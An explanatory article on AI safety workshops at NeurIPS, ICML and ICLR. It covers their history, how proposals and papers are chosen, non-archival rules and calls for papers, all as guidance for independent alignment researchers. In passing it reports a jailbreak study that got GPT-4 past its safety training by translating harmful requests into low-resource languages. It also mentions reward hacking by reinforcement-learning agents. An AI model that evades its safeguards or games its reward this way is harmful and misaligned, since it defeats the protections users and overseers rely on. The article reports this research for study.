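# Safety workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as venues for independent alignment research

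## What a conference workshop is and how it differs from the main conference

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) are the three largest conferences in machine learning. ICLR meets in spring, ICML in July and NeurIPS in December. Papers in the main conference go through the conference's own peer review and count as its publications. Each conference ends with one or two days of workshops.

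A workshop is a one-day meeting on a narrower subject than the main conference, run by volunteers who choose its topic, speakers and papers. The University of Edinburgh's *IRR*, course material for students, describes workshop papers as often more preliminary than conference and journal papers. Many workshops since 2022 have been about AI safety, and safety researchers outside universities and AI companies publish much of their early work there.

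### Why machine learning publishes at conferences

Researchers in most sciences formally publish their results in journals, but machine-learning researchers far prefer conferences. The position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) attributes this preference to faster review and publication, better visibility and larger impact. A theoretical computer scientist writing in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* gives two other reasons: talks convey the main ideas better than written papers do, and fixed deadlines make reviewing more efficient.

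Speed has since become a much weaker reason to publish at conferences. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out that arXiv, a website where authors post papers without waiting for peer review, now spreads ideas much better than conferences do. Conferences still provide reviewers' judgements and a chance to meet people who work on the same things. A researcher without a well-known employer probably has more use for both than a professor at a famous laboratory.

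The main conference is for finished work. ICML's 2026 call for papers asked for original and rigorous research in eight pages plus appendices, with every claim supported by reproducible experiments or sound theory. Accepted papers enter the proceedings, the conference's permanent published record. Review takes months. For NeurIPS 2026, papers were due by 6 May, with decisions expected on 24 September. During those twenty weeks, reviewers write their assessments, authors reply, the two sides discuss, and area chairs (researchers who each oversee a batch of papers) decide the outcome with more senior colleagues.

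The volume of AI papers is still growing. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025), another position paper, put AI publications at 21,400 in 2024 and forecast more than 65,000 a year by 2030 by extending the past decade's trend. That forecast may be too low, because ICLR alone looks set to receive over 60,000 submissions for its 2027 meeting, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), though submissions outnumber the resulting publications.

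### The conference chooses the workshops, and each workshop chooses its papers

Organisers apply to run a workshop by submitting a proposal, before they receive any papers. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by the workshop chairs (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues), allows three pages for the plan of the day and two more for the organisers and reviewers. The chairs weigh the importance and novelty of the topic, the speakers, the room for discussion, and the experience and diversity of the team.

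Conferences differ in how closely they review workshop proposals. NeurIPS gave each proposal at least two reviewers in 2026 and accepted 102 of 454, while ICLR gave each at least three reviews. ICML's two workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette, judged 247 proposals without outside reviewers (*Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, 2026). Each proposal went to one chair, who rejected it if it had any shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers or a vague division of work among the organisers. The chairs grouped the remaining 70 or so by topic, compared similar ones side by side, reread them all, and accepted 44 after several video calls. They say that personal taste decided some cases.

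Safety workshops have no reserved place in this competition. ICML's advice to applicants used "AI Safety" as its example of a topic of broad interest that would not set a proposal apart, and added that first or second editions stand a better chance than long-running series. NeurIPS and ICLR neither favor nor penalize a proposal for being part of a series. When several strong proposals cover similar ground, NeurIPS may accept one or two, while ICLR accepts one, according to its chairs (Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, in *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*). A workshop that accepted someone's paper last year may therefore not run this year, for reasons unrelated to the papers.

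Once a workshop has its slot, the organisers publish a call for papers, which states what people may submit, in what form and by when. The organisers also decide which papers to accept, and the conference sets only outer limits. NeurIPS, for instance, sets a deadline for these decisions. It also asks organisers to plan for enough reviewers that each paper gets three reviews and nobody reviews more than three papers, but this is a target for the proposal and is not listed as a hard requirement.

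When a workshop's name ends in "at NeurIPS", the conference's chairs have approved the plan for the workshop, but the conference's own reviewers have not judged its papers.

### One paper from the call to the poster

Suppose two people without university posts want to present a study of how a language model does arithmetic at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's weights and internal activations to learn how it computes its outputs. The organisers announced their call on 8 April. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) gave 8 May as the deadline for papers, 12 June for decisions, and 10 or 11 July for the meeting in Seoul. ICML had originally named 15 May as the last day for decisions at all its workshops, so a conference's general calendar is a poor guide to any one workshop's dates.

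To submit, the two need accounts on OpenReview, the website that the three conferences and most of their workshops use to receive, review and display papers. Someone who registers with an institutional e-mail address gets an account at once. Anyone else goes through moderation, which can take up to two weeks, according to the NeurIPS handbook for authors and reviewers. To be safe, the two should register by 24 April.

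Next, authors prepare a PDF. If the workshop uses double-blind review, which ICML defines as reviewers and authors not knowing each other's identities, they remove their names and anything else that identifies them. The main conferences all review double-blind, but workshops vary. The NeurIPS 2026 paper template, a copy of which is on Overleaf, has one setting for double-blind workshops and another for single-blind ones, where reviewers see the authors' names. Authors with no affiliation to list have some reason to prefer double-blind workshops.

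The organisers can reject a paper before any reviewer reads it, for example because it is off topic or far over the page limit. This is called a desk rejection. Volunteers review the rest. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked people who had written a paper in the field to review, so its reviewers and authors come largely from the same small community. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid there. NeurIPS rules say that organisers should not assess papers from their own organisation, and that organisers and their close associates may not submit to their own workshop.

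The organisers read the reviews and decide which papers to accept. Most accepted papers become posters. A few become spotlights, which come with a short talk, or orals, which come with a full one. The authors then usually get a short time to correct the text and upload a final "camera-ready" version. AI-Native Academia, a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on how AI is changing academic publishing, allows eleven days. At the workshop, authors tape up their posters and talk to whoever stops to look. ICML supplies each workshop with a room, a few microphones and the tape. Workshops on narrow subjects can draw large crowds. The NeurIPS 2025 edition of the mechanistic interpretability workshop drew over 600 people, according to ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

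This review process takes five weeks from deadline to decision, about a quarter of the time the NeurIPS main conference takes. That leaves little time for the long exchange between authors and reviewers that happens over the summer at NeurIPS.

### What "non-archival" means

A venue is non-archival if its accepted papers do not enter formal proceedings, so most other venues will still consider them. All NeurIPS workshops are non-archival. Workshop papers may still be public. NeurIPS lets workshop organisers decide whether to post them, and in 2026 ICLR required its workshops to make accepted papers available on OpenReview.

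Non-archival status matters because conferences otherwise forbid dual submission, which is having the same paper under review at two venues at once. NeurIPS permits dual submission to non-archival workshops, and the workshop welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS, so the two authors above can send the same study to both. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 6 May as the deadline for full papers, two days before the workshop's. The authors show the poster in Seoul in July. NeurIPS decides on 24 September, and if it accepts the paper, they present it again in Sydney, Atlanta or Paris between 8 and 11 December (NeurIPS lists slightly different days for each site). NeurIPS counts only the December version as a publication. If NeurIPS rejects the paper, they can try the next conference, since ICML also accepts work already shown at a workshop without published proceedings.

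The plan could fail if the workshop is archival, because NeurIPS treats an archival submission by overlapping authors as prior work and may reject a paper that adds too little to it.

NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to mention a workshop version if they recognise one, because doing so could break the authors' anonymity. The July acceptance therefore gives the paper no official advantage in September. The authors cannot revise the text under review until the decision, so comments made at the poster can help only with the written reply to reviewers or with the final version.

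It is normal for a workshop paper to go on to a conference, but the reverse is contentious. Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers that workshops should not include work already published at machine-learning conferences or papers from the main NeurIPS programme. The interpretability workshop in Seoul, however, welcomed papers that ICML's main conference had already accepted. A workshop's list can therefore include a newcomer's first draft and a finished conference paper, both labelled "accepted".

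### Affinity workshops

Conference programmes also list affinity workshops, such as Black in AI, LatinX in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning (WiML), which bring together people who share a background or identity. ICML chooses these separately from ordinary workshops, in consultation with its inclusion and accessibility chairs, and holds them during the main conference. It accepted four of seven proposals in 2026, and the other three were incomplete.

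For its symposium at ICML 2026, Women in Machine Learning (WiML) took one-page abstracts on any area of machine learning, including work already published, as long as the presenter was a woman or non-binary. Reviewers checked the abstracts for clarity, relevance and academic integrity. A safety researcher can present at such an event and meet useful people, but the reviewers don't rank the work against other safety research.

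### Independent alignment research, and why it might need a venue

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Independent alignment research takes place outside universities and AI companies. Some of it happens at nonprofits, including research groups with paid staff such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI. Some happens in fellowships such as MATS, which pair newcomers with mentors on a research project for weeks or months. Other people work alone, on a grant or savings. The boundary is blurry because a fellow's mentor may work at a university or an AI company.

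The main conferences' general rules don't require authors to hold a doctorate or a post. NeurIPS tells authors that they may leave the list of past publications in their OpenReview profile empty. The obstacles for independent researchers are practical. A doctoral student has a supervisor, a seminar to present in, and eventually a degree as evidence of the work's quality. Someone who has just left a three-month fellowship may have none of these, and may need to apply for the next position before a main conference has finished reviewing the paper. A few months may also be too short to produce eight or nine pages of finished research.

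ICLR's chairs, Araujo and colleagues, encourage every workshop to take short papers, such as a test of one simple idea or a re-analysis of someone else's result, partly to make workshops more accessible to authors outside the usual conference circuit. But the main conference is becoming harder for newcomers to enter. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR has put a limit on authors with no earlier paper at a major venue, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* attributes the limit to a shortage of qualified reviewers. A non-archival workshop paper would presumably not exempt an author from the limit, since the conference does not count it as a publication.

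A workshop can give independent researchers a deadline, some comments and an audience. It also gives them a line on a CV, but the value of that line is much less clear and depends on who reads it. A specialist can read the paper and ignore where it was accepted, but an admissions committee, employer or funder with many applications may see only the workshop and conference names. They may not know that the conference itself never reviewed the paper.

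## Which safety workshops have been held, and who ran them

These conferences hosted AI safety workshops well before 2022, though most used other names. In June 2016 six researchers ran Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at ICML in New York. In the call for papers, *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system with a good record would keep performing well on new or hostile inputs. His examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants. A researcher could work on this question without holding any view about superintelligent machines.

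The workshop ran again that December at NIPS, as NeurIPS was then called. In a second call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) added two topics to the earlier robustness, adaptation and monitoring: awareness, meaning a system's ability to recognise its own limitations, and value learning, meaning how a system could learn what its users care about. The sponsors included the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. CSER counted 29 papers and said that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". Neither of the 2016 calls lists existential risk as a topic.

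A third edition followed in 2017, and ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists its topics as robustness, awareness and adaptation. Value learning was no longer included, but NIPS held a workshop on it that December, called Aligned Artificial Intelligence. According to its description on NeurIPS's site, AI systems are like employees with bad incentives, and reinforcement-learning agents (programs trained by reward) often "hack" the reward they were given. The NeurIPS programme lists talks by Ian Goodfellow on adversarial robustness and Satinder Singh on avoiding side effects. One attendee's impression, in the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), was that near-term safety had become mainstream and long-term safety was slowly becoming so.

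ICLR first held workshops on separate topics in 2019, including Safe ML. Krakovna (2019) writes in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that a main goal was to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together. Only 5 of the 35 accepted papers were about long-term safety, while 14 were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples.

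The five papers on long-term problems had little in common. Ryan Carey altered some classic test environments so that an agent could score well without doing the intended task, then showed that a cautious kind of agent avoided doing so. Clark and Hadfield proposed that governments make AI developers buy regulatory services from a supervised private market. About 100 people attended the workshop. The panel thought interpretability would help with every safety problem, but there was also a warning that solutions to near-term problems might not work for long-term ones.

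### The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022

The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety met online on 9 December 2022. Two of its five organisers had experience: Krakovna had co-organised Safe ML, and Jacob Steinhardt had helped run both 2016 workshops. The others were Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and Nicholas Carlini. Hendrycks, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, divided the subject into four areas:

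- Robustness: systems that hold up against adversaries and in highly unusual situations.
- Monitoring: detecting anomalies, malicious use and functions nobody intended a model to have.
- Alignment: models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety: using machine learning against wider risks in how people handle AI, for example by defending against cyberattacks or improving officials' decisions.

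Robustness and monitoring had also been topics in 2016, but the prize money was much more unusual. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the workshop offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that discussed how their work related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI. A researcher with an ordinary robustness result could therefore win money by explaining how it might help reduce those risks. This gave researchers outside the safety community a reason to read its arguments. It also rewarded justifications written after the research was finished, even though these don't make the research more useful.

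The same issue of the newsletter advertised five other safety contests. They ranged from one offering $50,000 for detecting hidden functions in neural networks to one from the FTX Future Fund offering single prizes of up to $1.5 million for work on the future of AI.

The accepted papers varied a lot in how closely they related to alignment. Marius Hobbhahn, Eric Landgrebe and Elizabeth Barnes surveyed about 1,000 American workers on how society should settle moral disagreements, to see whether people would support aligning AI to a process of reflection. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that a single numerical reward cannot express some natural kinds of task. But one poster was about recognising images when some categories have few examples, and its abstract doesn't mention safety. Sam Bowman's invited talk was titled "What's the deal with AI safety?", so the organisers presumably expected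 newcomers.

### SoLaR

The Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) workshop was meant to bring together researchers who worry about advanced AI escaping human control and those who study bias and other present harms, two groups that often publish separately. For the first edition, at NeurIPS 2023, Anwar, Krueger and colleagues (2023) invited work on fairness, accountability, transparency and safety, including submissions from philosophy, law and policy.

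The programme did mix the two fields. Deborah Raji spoke on assessing real-world harms and Andy Zou on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. The best paper, by Yong, Menghini and Bach, belonged to both. They translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and got GPT-4 to give usable answers 79% of the time, which showed that unequal treatment of languages had become a security risk for everyone.

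For the second edition, at NeurIPS 2024, Anwar, Krueger and colleagues (2024) set a more explicit aim in *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*. They wanted dialogue between the AI safety community and the FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) community, and between technical and policy people. They also planned a panel on whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Six of the twelve organisers had also organised the previous year's workshop.

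In October 2025 the SoLaR workshop moved to the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in Montreal. It had two tracks with separate reviewers, one for typical machine-learning papers and one for socio-technical work such as studies with human participants or policy arguments (SoLaR, 2025). This is sensible, because a machine-learning reviewer may mark down a policy paper for having no experiments, but it also kept the two communities from judging each other's work.

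### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshops

Interpretability had been one topic among several at the earlier workshops, but it got a full day at ICML 2024 in Vienna, where seven organisers ran the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. They complained that researchers in industry and academia were working in separate circles, with slightly different notation and terms, and hoped to connect the two groups. The speakers included David Bau and, by video, Chris Olah.

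Authors' talks and posters took up four hours of the day, and the three invited talks took at most an hour and a half. At SoLaR 2023, the six invited speakers had four hours between them, while authors had a ninety-minute poster session and three papers also got five-minute talks. For someone who wants comments on a first paper, this difference may matter more than which conference hosts the workshop.

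The organisers in Vienna also welcomed attendees with no research experience and planned a hands-on tutorial with TransformerLens, a software package for examining language models. The evening social was by invitation, though anyone could apply for one. The prizes were $1,000 for the best paper, $500 for second place and $250 for third.

The second edition was held at NeurIPS 2025, and the third at ICML in Seoul on 10 July 2026. ICML's programme lists two organisers for the third, Andrew Lee and Ivan Arcuschin Moreno, neither of whom was on the 2024 team. Its theme was the debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches, or roughly, whether to aim for whatever is useful now or for a full understanding of how networks work. The 2024 organisers had already raised the pragmatic side when they noted criticism that the field picks toy tasks and asked for cases where its methods beat simpler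 ones, such as fine-tuning, in a "fair fight".

### Other safety, trust and governance workshops

Many workshops cover part of the subject. The table gives a selection from *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024), ICML's 2026 programme and NeurIPS's 2026 announcement.

| Workshop | Conference | Subject | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Teaming GenAI | NeurIPS 2024 | What attacks on generative AI can teach | Salim and colleagues |
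| Safe Generative AI | NeurIPS 2024 | Safety of generative models | Salim and colleagues |
| Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents | NeurIPS 2024 | Safety of AI agents | Salim and colleagues |
| Regulatable ML | NeurIPS 2024 | Gaps between research and regulation | Salim and colleagues |
| Evaluating Evaluations | NeurIPS 2024 | Measuring the broader impacts of generative AI | Salim and colleagues |
| Pluralistic Alignment | NeurIPS 2024, ICML 2026 | Aligning AI with groups whose values conflict | Salim and colleagues; ICML |
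| Technical AI Governance Research | ICML 2025, ICML 2026 | Evaluations, safeguards and access controls | ICML |
| Agents in the Wild | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS 2026 | Safety and security of AI agents | ICML; NeurIPS |
| Trustworthy AI for Good | ICML and NeurIPS 2026 | Connecting model safety with social benefit and policy | ICML; NeurIPS |
| Failure Modes in Agentic AI | ICML 2026 | Reproducing, diagnosing and fixing agents' failures | ICML |
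| Impact of Memorization on Trustworthy Foundation Models (2nd) | ICML 2026 | Models that leak their training data | ICML |
| Foundations of Language Model Security | NeurIPS 2026 | Theory, practice and limits of security | NeurIPS |
| Trustworthy AI Evaluation | NeurIPS 2026 | Reliable testing of AI systems | NeurIPS |

Lisa Soder and Kevin Wei organised the 2026 governance workshop because, they wrote, their field had no consistent, dedicated place to share research. Agents in the Wild has had three editions in a single year. Its organisers told ICML that the need for it had become more urgent since the first edition, because agents now meet in online communities with little human oversight.

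### Two similar names

SafeAI is a workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), not at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. SafeAI (2022) ran online over two days and aimed to combine theoretical and practical safety with ethical and legal questions. Its organisers came from a wider range of organisations than usual, including the defence company Lockheed Martin and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. In their opening remarks, they admitted that it was "probably possible to harshly criticise any paper here today", because each was likely to have missed some important issue, and asked for constructive criticism.

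SafeAI also publishes formal proceedings, which makes it archival, unlike the NeurIPS workshops. *SafeAI@AAAI 2022*, on the computer science bibliography dblp, lists them as volume 3087 of CEUR Workshop Proceedings. SafeAI also gave a best paper award. According to its *Best Paper Award* page (2022), the workshop chairs voted on the papers with the best review scores, and the winners received only a certificate.

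The nonprofit FAR.AI holds its Alignment Workshops alongside the big conferences, but they are not part of the conference programmes and do not compete for slots in them. Speaking at one is therefore not the same as speaking at a NeurIPS or ICML workshop.

### Competing for a slot in 2026

Workshop proposals are now less likely to be accepted than many authors expect. In 2026, NeurIPS accepted about 22% of valid proposals and ICML about 18%. ICLR received 151 proposals, up from 122 the year before, and accepted 40 of the 135 valid ones, or about 30%. It could not take more because of the number of rooms at its venue in Rio de Janeiro.

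In 2024, Salim and colleagues accepted 56 of 204 workshop proposals at NeurIPS. The number of workshops has almost doubled since then, but proposals have grown faster, so the acceptance rate has fallen from 27% to 22%. NeurIPS also struggles to find reviewers for the proposals; in 2026 it invited 1,021 and recruited 353. At ICLR, 74 reviewers wrote 417 reviews, an average of 5.6 each.

Proposals on popular subjects have a lower chance of being accepted. Neu and Paquette counted at least 60 ICML proposals with some form of "agentic AI" in the title, many with the same aims and even the same speakers, and accepted only a handful. A proposal for a workshop on agent safety has to compete with all of these. A team with an unusual safety topic may have a better chance if it can persuade the chairs that the topic matters to attendees.

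In the NeurIPS criteria, Zamzmi and colleagues ask applicants to explain why the workshop is needed now, what could go wrong if it doesn't happen, and how it differs from the hundreds of earlier NeurIPS workshops. They prefer focused workshops to broad ones, and warn against long lists of "celebrity" speakers with little connection to the topic. The chairs decide by consensus after reading the reviews, rather than by adding up scores, and also try to balance research areas across the programme.

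In 2026, NeurIPS began limiting each workshop to eight organisers and each person to two proposals. The chairs suggest five or six organisers. If someone is on three proposals, the chairs can remove that person from all of them or reject the proposals. Nobody may join a team after the deadline. There were still five violations. ICML also set a maximum of eight organisers. Both SoLaR teams at NeurIPS had twelve, so neither would qualify today.

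Organisers also may not give talks at their own workshops. The ban on papers from their close associates is more awkward for small organisations. It covers an organiser's doctoral students and postdocs, and presumably fellows too. If so, when a fellowship mentor helps run the most relevant workshop of the year, their fellows can't submit papers to it.

### Why no series is sure to return

A successful workshop series has to compete for its place again each time. At NeurIPS, a returning team must report its past submission, acceptance and attendance numbers, and must include people who have not organised the workshop before. The chairs complain that some returning teams rely too heavily on past popularity and offer less creative plans. At ICML, the chairs sometimes had to choose between a returning workshop and a new group's proposal on the same subject, and Neu and Paquette say that they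 decided case by case.

Workshop series don't always return to the same conference each year. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 NeurIPS list includes a workshop called Machine Learning Safety. SoLaR moved to COLM after two years. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop drew a large crowd at NeurIPS 2025 but is not on the 2026 list. NeurIPS publishes only the titles it accepts, so some of these teams may not have applied.

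### What NeurIPS 2026 offers on safety

NeurIPS has warned that unreliable, unofficial lists of its 2026 workshops are circulating, so authors choosing a workshop for this December are better off using the official list.

The word "safety" appears in two of the 102 titles, those of the third edition of Agents in the Wild and a workshop on child safety. Judging by titles alone, perhaps ten workshops are mainly about safety, security, trust or understanding models. They include Who Verifies the Agents? and Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems, as well as those in the table. The closest substitutes for the mechanistic interpretability workshop are probably Interpretability as a Science, in Sydney, and Interpretability for Discovery, in Atlanta. Interpretability for Discovery is more about learning new facts from models than about making them safe.

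The same rough count for 2024 also gives about ten safety workshops, but from a programme a little over half the size, so safety's share has fallen considerably. Titles can mislead, though. More than twenty of the 2026 workshops have "agent" or "agentic" in their names, and some of those will surely accept papers on how agents go wrong. An independent researcher with a result on deceptive agents therefore has more options than the list suggests, but may get reviewers at those workshops who care mostly about performance.

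### Who organises and who pays

Most of the organisers whose affiliations are known came from universities. The two workshops of 2016 and the interpretability workshop of 2024 had eighteen organiser positions in total, and people from universities held fourteen of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was among the first to work on alignment, held two. Google DeepMind and a small research group called Pr(Ai)²R held one each. One of the university organisers in 2024 was also a visiting researcher at Google. These figures are only a sample, because the conference websites name the organisers of most other workshops without giving their employers.

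Several people have been involved in more than one of these workshops. David Krueger presented a paper at Safe ML in 2019, gave a talk at the ML Safety Workshop in 2022 and then co-organised SoLaR. Bowman was a speaker in 2022 and an organiser in 2023. Kayo Yin helped to run both SoLaR and the interpretability workshop in 2024, and two of that year's SoLaR organisers, Maarten Sap and Liwei Jiang, were on the Pluralistic Alignment team in 2026. This overlap is normal for a young field, and it lets newcomers meet many of its influential people by attending one or two workshops. It also means that a few people have had a large say in what counts as safety research at these conferences.

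Some of the workshop funding has come from philanthropy. The sponsors at NIPS 2016 were the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The source of the prize money is much less clear. The newsletter that announced the $100,000 in prizes in 2022 did not list a donor, and neither did the website of the 2024 interpretability workshop, which had three cash prizes totaling $1,750.

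## What the calls for papers ask for

Organisers write their own submission rules, which differ even within one conference. At ICML, the AI4GOOD workshop's *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026) allowed submissions as short as two pages, while the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop's *Pluralistic AI* (2026) required at least four.

The table compares these two workshops with all three editions of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, two editions of SoLaR and an ICLR workshop on interpretable, robust and safe models. When SoLaR moved to COLM, its organisers kept nearly all the rules from SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024) in SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2025). The ICLR rules come from the ICLR 2026 Workshop's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) and from ICLR's general guidance to organisers. A dash means that the organisers' announcements don't cover that point.

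| Workshop | Pages | Review | Under review elsewhere | Already accepted elsewhere | Work welcomed | Duty to review | AI-written text | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2024 | Up to 4 or up to 8 | Double-blind | Yes | No, except at other workshops | Negative results, tools, datasets, tutorials, position pieces | — | — | Workshop registration is enough |
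| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, NeurIPS 2025 | Up to 4 or up to 9 | — | Yes | — | Replications, critiques, tools, teaching materials, position pieces | Requested of first authors | — | — |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML 2026 | — | — | Yes | Yes, including ICML papers | Work at any stage | Volunteers | Screening before review | About 200 posters in person, others virtual |
| SoLaR, NeurIPS 2024; SoLaR, COLM 2025 | Up to 5 | Double-blind, at least 2 reviewers | Yes | Only non-scientific papers from outside machine learning | Works in progress, position and policy papers | — | — | — |
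| Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, ICML 2026 | 4 to 8 | Double-blind, at least 3 reviewers | — | — | Works in progress, position and policy papers | One author per paper | — | In person |
| AI4GOOD workshop, ICML 2026 | 2 to 8 | Double-blind | Yes | Yes | Wide range of topics | Volunteers | — | Hybrid, but talks in person |
| ICLR 2026 Workshop on trustworthy AI | Up to 4 or up to 9 | Double-blind | Not ruled out | Not if the venue is archival | Original work | — | No AI-generated short papers | In person, with exceptions |

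### Papers that another venue has already accepted

Most of these organisers will consider a paper that is under review elsewhere. They disagree much more about papers already accepted by another venue, and the interpretability workshop has reversed its position.

In 2024 the interpretability organisers refused anything that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had published or accepted, but allowed papers from other workshops. The next call, from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), still invited papers "outlining new research". A month later, in the workshop's *Reminder* (2025), the organisers stressed that they also wanted replications and critiques of existing work. By April 2026 they were inviting work at any stage, including papers that ICML's main conference had already accepted.

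The organisers said in 2026 that their reason was that the workshop is non-archival. But it was also non-archival and held at ICML in 2024, so neither fact explains the change. Perhaps they wanted to include the best recent work, since many of its authors would be in Seoul anyway.

The new rule suits an independent researcher who has just got a paper into ICML better than one with a first draft, because space is scarce. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), written by the workshop's programme chairs, reports that the 2026 workshop had roughly 200 places for posters. The chairs accepted further papers that met their standard as virtual posters. A finished conference paper may therefore take an in-person place from a newcomer's draft even when both are good enough to accept.

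Other organisers have kept stricter rules. The ICLR workshop desk-rejected papers that an archival venue had accepted before the submission deadline. This fits Araujo and colleagues' advice to organisers that ICLR workshops should not mainly show work from earlier machine-learning conferences.

SoLaR's organisers don't accept scientific papers that have already appeared at an archival venue. They do allow philosophy, law and policy papers that have, unless the venue was one of the main machine-learning ones. This exception seems reasonable, because few machine-learning researchers will have read a law journal.

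### When a non-archival paper still counts as published

Other venues may count a workshop paper as published even if the workshop's organisers declare it non-archival. The AI4GOOD organisers warn that CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, does this for peer-reviewed workshop papers of more than four pages.

Suppose two researchers have a six-page study of images that make a model ignore its safety training. They want comments on it this summer and hope to submit a fuller version to CVPR afterwards. The study is within the AI4GOOD page limit, so they submit it there, and the organisers accept it. The researchers can still send the study to NeurIPS or ICML. But CVPR counts the workshop paper as a publication, so submitting the same results there could break its rules on prior publication.

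Cutting the paper to four pages and moving the rest to an appendix would have avoided the conflict with CVPR. Four pages would also fit the short tracks at the interpretability and ICLR workshops. Pluralistic Alignment requires at least four pages, so four is the only length that meets both its rules and CVPR's.

An experiment moved to the appendix to save space may not help the paper, though. In 2024 the interpretability organisers allowed unlimited appendices but did not expect reviewers to read them. The authors should also ask CVPR whether its page count includes references and appendices, which AI4GOOD excludes from its own limit. The AI4GOOD organisers say that authors are responsible for checking such rules, and that some journals decide case by case.

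A language-model paper that will never go to CVPR can safely run to six pages at these workshops. Authors still need to check each workshop's rules, because some have archival tracks. NeurIPS treats its workshops as non-archival, but one at NeurIPS 2025 published its own proceedings. *Call for Papers NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Symmetry, Geometry and Neural Representations* (Azeglio, 2025) listed mechanistic interpretability among its topics and had two tracks, one for papers of up to nine pages, which went into a proceedings series, and one for abstracts of up to four pages. A six-page paper would have fitted only the proceedings track, where it would have become a formal publication.

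BlackboxNLP, another interpretability workshop, also has two tracks. Full papers go into the Association for Computational Linguistics' archive, and authors cannot publish them elsewhere, according to the workshop's *Call for Papers*. Authors who want to publish elsewhere can instead submit a two-page abstract, which may also present work that has already appeared at another venue. The organisers don't select abstracts by double-blind review, so acceptance is weaker evidence of quality than it is for a full paper.

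### Short, unfinished and unusual papers

Short page limits help people with little time. A four-page paper is half the length ICML's main conference allows, and one clean experiment is probably enough to fill it without padding. SoLaR limits all submissions to five pages, so a short paper doesn't have to compete with long ones.

Several organisers also accept unfinished work. SoLaR and Pluralistic Alignment both invite works in progress. In 2025 the interpretability organisers said that inconclusive results were fine if authors clearly documented the strengths and weaknesses of their work, but that they would reject papers that played down or left out serious limitations. This policy suits careful beginners, who can get a modest result accepted by being honest about it, though reviewers may not notice when a careless author leaves out a limitation.

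The same organisers assessed whether others could reproduce the results. They strongly encouraged authors to release code, models and data, and suggested a website for sharing code anonymously. Independent researchers can prepare code for release without a well-known employer, though it takes time.

Novelty matters less at the workshops than at the main conference, although the rules are not entirely consistent. In 2024, reviewers for the interpretability workshop had to judge originality and novelty, technical strength and relevance. The organisers also invited negative results, coding tutorials and clear explanations of existing ideas, but a tutorial seems unlikely to score well on novelty. The 2025 call was clearer because it explicitly invited replications of other people's work, while the ICLR workshop still required original content.

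Software can count as a contribution too. In the discussion under the 2024 announcement, *Would a tooling paper be appropriate for this workshop?* (2024), a developer asked about a tool for inspecting models and was told that it sounded like a fairly good fit. The developer was advised to write the paper so that an interpretability researcher would want to use the tool, with examples of hard tasks it had made easy. Showing that a tool is useful is easier to do in four pages than proving a new theory.

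People who write about policy or philosophy have fewer options. SoLaR's socio-technical track, which was reviewed separately, was open to them in 2024 and 2025. As a rough guide, its organisers said the track would suit papers suitable for FAccT or AIES, two conferences on the social effects of AI. They encouraged authors to add a statement on the ethical and social consequences of their work. Pluralistic Alignment welcomes position and policy papers but has no separate reviewers for them.

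None of these organisers requires authors to have a university post. Double-blind review should hide whether they have one, although reviewers in a small field may guess. SoLaR lets authors read their reviews, so they get some comments even if their paper is rejected. At AI4GOOD, authors who are unsure whether their paper is on topic should submit anyway, and the organisers keep any desk rejection private.

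### Papers written by AI

Most of the announcements don't cover AI-written text. ICLR is the exception, but only for short papers. Araujo and colleagues barred AI-generated papers from the short tracks of every ICLR workshop in 2026 because these tracks exist to help people take part. Authors may use AI assistance, but a human must have done most of the writing and thinking. Organisers of workshops that allow AI systems as main authors had to explain in their proposal which systems people could use and how humans would check the work.

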